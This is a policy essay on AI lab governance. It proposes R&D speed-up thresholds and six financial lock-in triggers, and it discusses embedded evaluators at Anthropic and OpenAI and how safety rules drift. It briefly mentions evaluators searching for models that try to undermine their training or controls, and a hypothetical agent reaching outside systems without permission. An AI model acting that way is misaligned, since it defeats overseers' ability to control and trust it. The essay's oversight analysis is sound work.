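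Anthropic has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The research group METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

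In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ideally, an early-warning threshold is crossed while the risk is still low. But an exact threshold invites argument over whether 1.97 counts as 2, and the company that would have to act also does the measuring.

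A lab can allow for this by acting at a lower reading. Suppose it estimates that AI has made its research 1.9 times as fast, and that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. There is then a 37% chance that the true figure is at least 2. If the lab wants to keep that chance below 10%, it has to act when its estimate reaches

2 − 1.28 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6.

Capability test results can go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would more than triple between two tests six months apart. They also found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

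Incidents are easier to recognise than abilities, but a trigger based on incidents works only after something has gone wrong. Incidents can also happen long before a model goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. So a lab's danger triggers need to cover training and internal use as well as release. For example, a lab could require that if an agent reaches any outside system without permission, the engineer on duty stops the run before anyone investigates.

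### Six measures of lock-in

Two days after Anthropic filed to sell shares, Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposed three tests for an AI company's board in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). He asked whether anyone has the authority to order a pause, whether the company has the money to sustain it, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Under his proposal, the board would decide in advance what evidence would trigger a pause, what must change before work restarts, and who can override the decision. Anyone who overrides it would have to record the reasons before the release. To test whether the company has enough money, the chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including which computing bills continue and what the company owes its customers.

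These are sensible questions, but a board that waits until just before a launch to ask them may be too late, because the company may already have signed contracts that make a delay unaffordable. The money test would be more useful if the company also applied it before signing a large contract or selling shares. Sharma set no pass mark and called the 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard.

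The table below lists six triggers based on this idea. The thresholds are only starting points for a board's discussion, since no lab has a record of using them.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Threshold | Who must act | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months of pause the lab could fund | Cash, agreed future costs, and revenue less 15% | Under 12 months | Chief financial officer | Sign no new fixed contracts until the figure recovers |
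| Fixed computing payments against cash | Payments due within two years that the lab cannot cancel, divided by cash | Above 1 | Head of computing | Get a right to cancel or resell capacity before signing |
| Revenue from the largest customers | Sales records, counting resellers as customers | One above 20%, or five above 50% | Head of sales | Put a right to suspend models for safety into the next contract |
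| Critical services with no substitute | Customer surveys and switch-off drills | Any service without a tested fallback | Head of product | Postpone that customer's launch until the fallback works |
| Staff wealth tied to the next share sale | Share register and payroll | Median employee would receive more than a year's pay | Chair of the board's pay committee | Finish any open safety review before setting a date for the sale |
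| Board's freedom to replace the chief executive | Company charter, investor agreements and supply contracts | A supplier must consent, or the votes depend on the chief executive | A named independent director | Remove the clause or fill the empty seat before the next large deal |

The lab takes each action before signing the deal that would cross the threshold, because afterwards it may have nothing left to bargain with. For example, a cloud company that wants a ten-year order may agree to a cancellation right, but it has no reason to add one once the lab has signed.

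### A 90-day delay at two stages of growth

An invented lab shows how the first measure works. Suppose a 90-day delay to its next model would cost it 15% of its revenue for that quarter, while its costs would stay the same. The months of pause that it could fund are

3 × cash / (quarterly costs − 0.85 × quarterly revenue).

Early on, the lab earns $600 million a quarter, spends $650 million and has $1.2 billion in cash. During the delay its revenue falls to $510 million a quarter, so it burns $140 million a quarter and its cash would last about 26 months. Later, the lab earns $4.5 billion a quarter, spends $7 billion and has $5 billion in cash. During a delay at that point it burns $3.175 billion a quarter, and its cash would last less than five months.

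If the lab took two years to move from the first position to the second, and each figure grew at a steady percentage rate, it would have fallen below twelve months a little over nine months in.

| Time | Quarterly revenue | Quarterly costs | Cash | Burn during a delay | Months it could fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $600m | $650m | $1,200m | $140m | 25.7 |
| 9 months | $1,277m | $1,585m | $2,049m | $499m | 12.3 |
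| 12 months | $1,643m | $2,133m | $2,449m | $736m | 10.0 |
| 24 months | $4,500m | $7,000m | $5,000m | $3,175m | 4.7 |

The lab looks more successful at every stage. Its revenue grows more than sevenfold and its cash more than fourfold, but its costs grow almost elevenfold.

Lost revenue from the delay accounts for only $675 million of the later lab's burn. The other $2.5 billion is the loss it was making anyway. The lab could survive 90 days, but it would end with $1.8 billion, enough for about two months at its normal rate of loss. It would also have to persuade investors to put in more money just after telling them that its new model was late. A board that foresaw this would be tempted to release the model.

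Suppose that nine months in, the lab considers a computing contract that would add $100 million a quarter to its costs. The number of months it could fund would drop from 12.3 to 10.3, so the chief financial officer could not sign. The lab could still raise about $350 million first, get a right to cancel, or sign a smaller contract that adds about $13 million a quarter. Fifteen months later, it would need $12.7 billion in cash to pass the same test but would have $5 billion.

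The formula holds the loss at 15% however long the pause lasts, but customers would probably leave faster as rivals released better models. So a reading of 26 months doesn't mean that a lab could pause for that long, and a twelve-month floor is less cautious than it looks.

### Trying the measures on Anthropic and OpenAI

The test of how long a lab could afford to pause has to use the computing bills the lab has agreed to pay, not last year's. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash during the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If it had lost 15% of its revenue in that period, about $5 billion, its operations would still have generated cash. A test based on those figures would leave out the steep rise coming in Anthropic's computing bills, and would wrongly imply that the company could pause almost indefinitely.

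A rough version that uses future bills gives a more believable answer. It assumes that revenue stays at 85% of the third quarter's level, or about $58 billion a year, and that costs other than computing stay at $7.7 billion a quarter. Payments to suppliers are $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that. Anthropic would use up about $44 billion in the first year and $90 billion a year after that, so its roughly $212 billion would last nearly three years, comfortably passing the twelve-month test.

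It would barely pass the second measure, because payments due within two years come to about $188 billion, or 0.89 times its cash. Before the share sale, when Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, the ratio would have been 1.4.

OpenAI's position looks tighter, though the only full accounts are from 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on figures that reached the press, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. With 15% less revenue, OpenAI would have needed about $23 billion to fund a year, though less of it in cash, since it probably paid some costs in shares.

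#### Customers and critical services

PitchBook (2026), in research from before the share sale, identified Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest sources of revenue, presumably because they resell Claude through their cloud services. A lab that counted only final users would miss this. Anthropic's customer base seems broad, since Sacra counted more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000. A useful measure is the number of companies that could each cut off a fifth of a lab's income with one decision.

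Long contracts can reduce that risk, and Anthropic has few of them. Kahn reported that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to about eight weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. As Anthropic signs more long contracts, it could reserve the right to suspend a model for safety without paying a penalty. Customers would probably want a lower price or a guaranteed older model in return. Either would cost much less than breaking the contract later.

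Critical services are harder to measure because customers may not know how much they depend on a model. A hospital might list a second supplier that it has never used. The lab could test this dependence with a drill, switching off the model for an hour with the customer's agreement so that both can see what stops working. The Department of War needed more than three months to move two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic, so a lab should expect some drills to reveal more dependence than the customer expected.

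#### Staff and the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive just before a share sale that would have made many employees rich. Smaller, regular sales would give staff less to lose on any one date. A company could also promise that a safety review would postpone a sale rather than cancel it. These measures matter less once a company is listed and staff can sell their shares on the market, although they still lose money if the price falls.

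Anthropic does well on the formal part of the last test. Its filing creates five classes of shares, only one of which was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shares its cloud suppliers hold give them almost no say in who runs the company.

A vacant board seat could matter more than a supplier's vote. According to the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, shortly before the listing the trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the trust's three directors had wanted to replace him and the other three had not, he could apparently have cast the deciding vote on his own job. Filling the seat would have given the trust's directors a majority. Since Anthropic's president chairs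 the board, an independent director should be responsible for checking for such vacancies.

A commercial partner can also influence a lab's decisions without a formal vote. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire the staff helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. A lab could ask each large supplier for a written promise to keep providing computing power on the same terms for six months after any change of chief executive. A promise not to hire the lab's staff would be harder to get, because competition law restricts such agreements.

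### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab with much of an employee's access. Anthropic announced in October that METR had started this kind of work there (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

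Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that condition matters. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry, and METR listed which evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

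OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

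Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, though he welcomed it as a voluntary step. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to present a partial check as a full one. Six weeks may be long enough to judge a set of tests, but it is too short to see whether OpenAI sticks to its rules when a launch is running late.

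Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even the fuller arrangement was worthless as a check, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

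His point about independence is reasonable, but METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have stayed quiet. His point about authority is stronger. METR can report that Anthropic has reached a trigger, but it cannot make anyone act.

An advantage of lock-in triggers is that most can be checked without AI experts. Accounting firms already check cash, leases and contracts for every listed company, under much stricter independence rules than any that apply to METR, which evaluates AI models. An auditor wouldn't need to learn how a lab trains its models to confirm how many months of pause it could fund. Technical evaluators would still have to run the switch-off drills.

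### How triggers fail

Managers can follow every rule and still drift into danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI labs. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode its rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier, until the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Before two 737 MAX planes crashed, Boeing had gradually given a minor piece of software more control over the aircraft. Staff assessed every change as acceptable, and Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the regulator.

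The hypothetical lab could drift in the same way. After twelve months of growth, it could fund a pause of only ten months, and the chief financial officer might ask for an exception because the new contract was a bargain. Nothing bad would follow from granting it. A year later, the lab would be able to fund a pause of less than five months, even though each exception would have looked small.

Barkett and colleagues recommend separating the authority to halt a model from the authority to release it, requiring fresh evidence of safety at each new stage of a release, and having managers answer safety objections in writing. For lock-in triggers, this means that the chief executive should not be able to grant exceptions. An independent director could grant them in writing, for one quarter at a time.

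They admit that because they chose three famous disasters, their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many organisations may bend their rules for decades without an accident.

#### Moving the threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can move it when close to reaching it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its threshold for AI research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons. Some changes are improvements, because early thresholds are often badly drafted.

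Barkett and colleagues suggest tracking whether a company's revisions follow new safety evidence, which would suggest it is learning, or competitive events, which would suggest it is drifting. Anthropic's record is mixed by that standard. It lengthened the gap between its tests in 2024 partly because the science was immature, but it explained the 2026 rewrite mainly by what rivals were doing.

A company could make tighter thresholds take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months, so that nobody could loosen a threshold to let through a model or contract already under consideration. The company might occasionally have to keep a bad threshold for those six months, but an independent director could grant a temporary exception and publish the reasons.

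#### Gaming the figures

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely depending on what is counted. Kahn reported at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases included, while the company reported $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations in its mid-November filing. A manager who wanted to pass a test could choose the lowest figure, so the board should fix the definition in advance and have the auditor apply it.

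A lab can also pass the money test honestly in a way that worsens other kinds of lock-in. The quickest way to fund a longer pause is to sell shares, which gives more people a stake in growth and raises the value of the staff's holdings. Anthropic's listing improved its ratio of payments to cash in this way. A lab therefore needs all six measures, and shouldn't use a good reading on one to excuse a bad reading on another.

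Lock-in triggers should give a lab less reason to avoid bad news than Anthropic's old pause rule did, because a lab that hits one would usually have to renegotiate a contract rather than pause.

#### False alarms and the price of flexibility

Some alarms will be false, and a lab that answers every one with a long pause will soon start ignoring them. Suppose only one alarm in five is real. If the later of the two invented labs responded to each of five alarms with a 90-day delay, it would lose about $3.4 billion, most of its cash. A two-week check would cost about $105 million if the loss is proportional to the time. Checking all five alarms and adding a full delay for the real one would cost $1.2 billion. So a trigger should normally start a short stop with a fixed end date, and the lab should extend it only if the check finds evidence that the danger is real.

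A less obvious cost of lock-in triggers is that flexible computing power is expensive. According to Sacra, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity. At the earlier ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on computing for the same revenue. A lab that refuses long contracts may pay a premium like this every quarter. Croy had this kind of cost in mind when he questioned Collingridge's advice.

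The lab could still sign long contracts for the capacity it would need to serve existing customers during a pause, and pay more for flexibility only on the capacity it uses for training.

#### Rivals who carry on

Competitive pressure is a serious objection to long pauses but a weaker one to lock-in triggers, which limit how a lab pays for its growth without requiring it to stop building. The triggers can still slow a lab down, because a supplier that loses patience over a cancellation clause may sell the computers to someone else.

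How much a lab would lose by falling slightly behind is debatable. Amodei's main reason for staying in front is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but he concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent, though less powerfully. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats that concession as an argument against racing to lead at all. The concession suggests that Anthropic would lose little of the influence it says it wants if it delayed by a few weeks, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a lab in second place might also find it harder to raise money.

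#### Who could make a lab comply

Sharma's third test, consequences for managers who bypass the rules, is the hardest for a lab to pass on its own. Under Anthropic's filed trust agreement, outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's market value, such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' vehicle can also enforce the terms, but all are insiders.

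A lab could give outsiders more power by putting its triggers into contracts. Lenders already write financial conditions into loans and can demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. A lender could require a lab to keep enough cash for a 90-day delay, which would also protect the lender. A listed lab could publish the six figures in its accounts, where a false statement might expose it to lawsuits from investors.

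These methods protect the company's investors and lenders, whose interests differ from the public's. A lender wants to be repaid and may be glad if a profitable but dangerous model goes on sale. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence, but think regulation is needed as well.

The federal law that Amodei outlined in November would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry. His outline has no separate principle on labs' finances. Congress could add a requirement that every frontier lab hold enough money to fund a pause of a set length, so that a lab's rivals would also have to pay for that flexibility. It could also let a regulator block new computing commitments by any lab that falls short.
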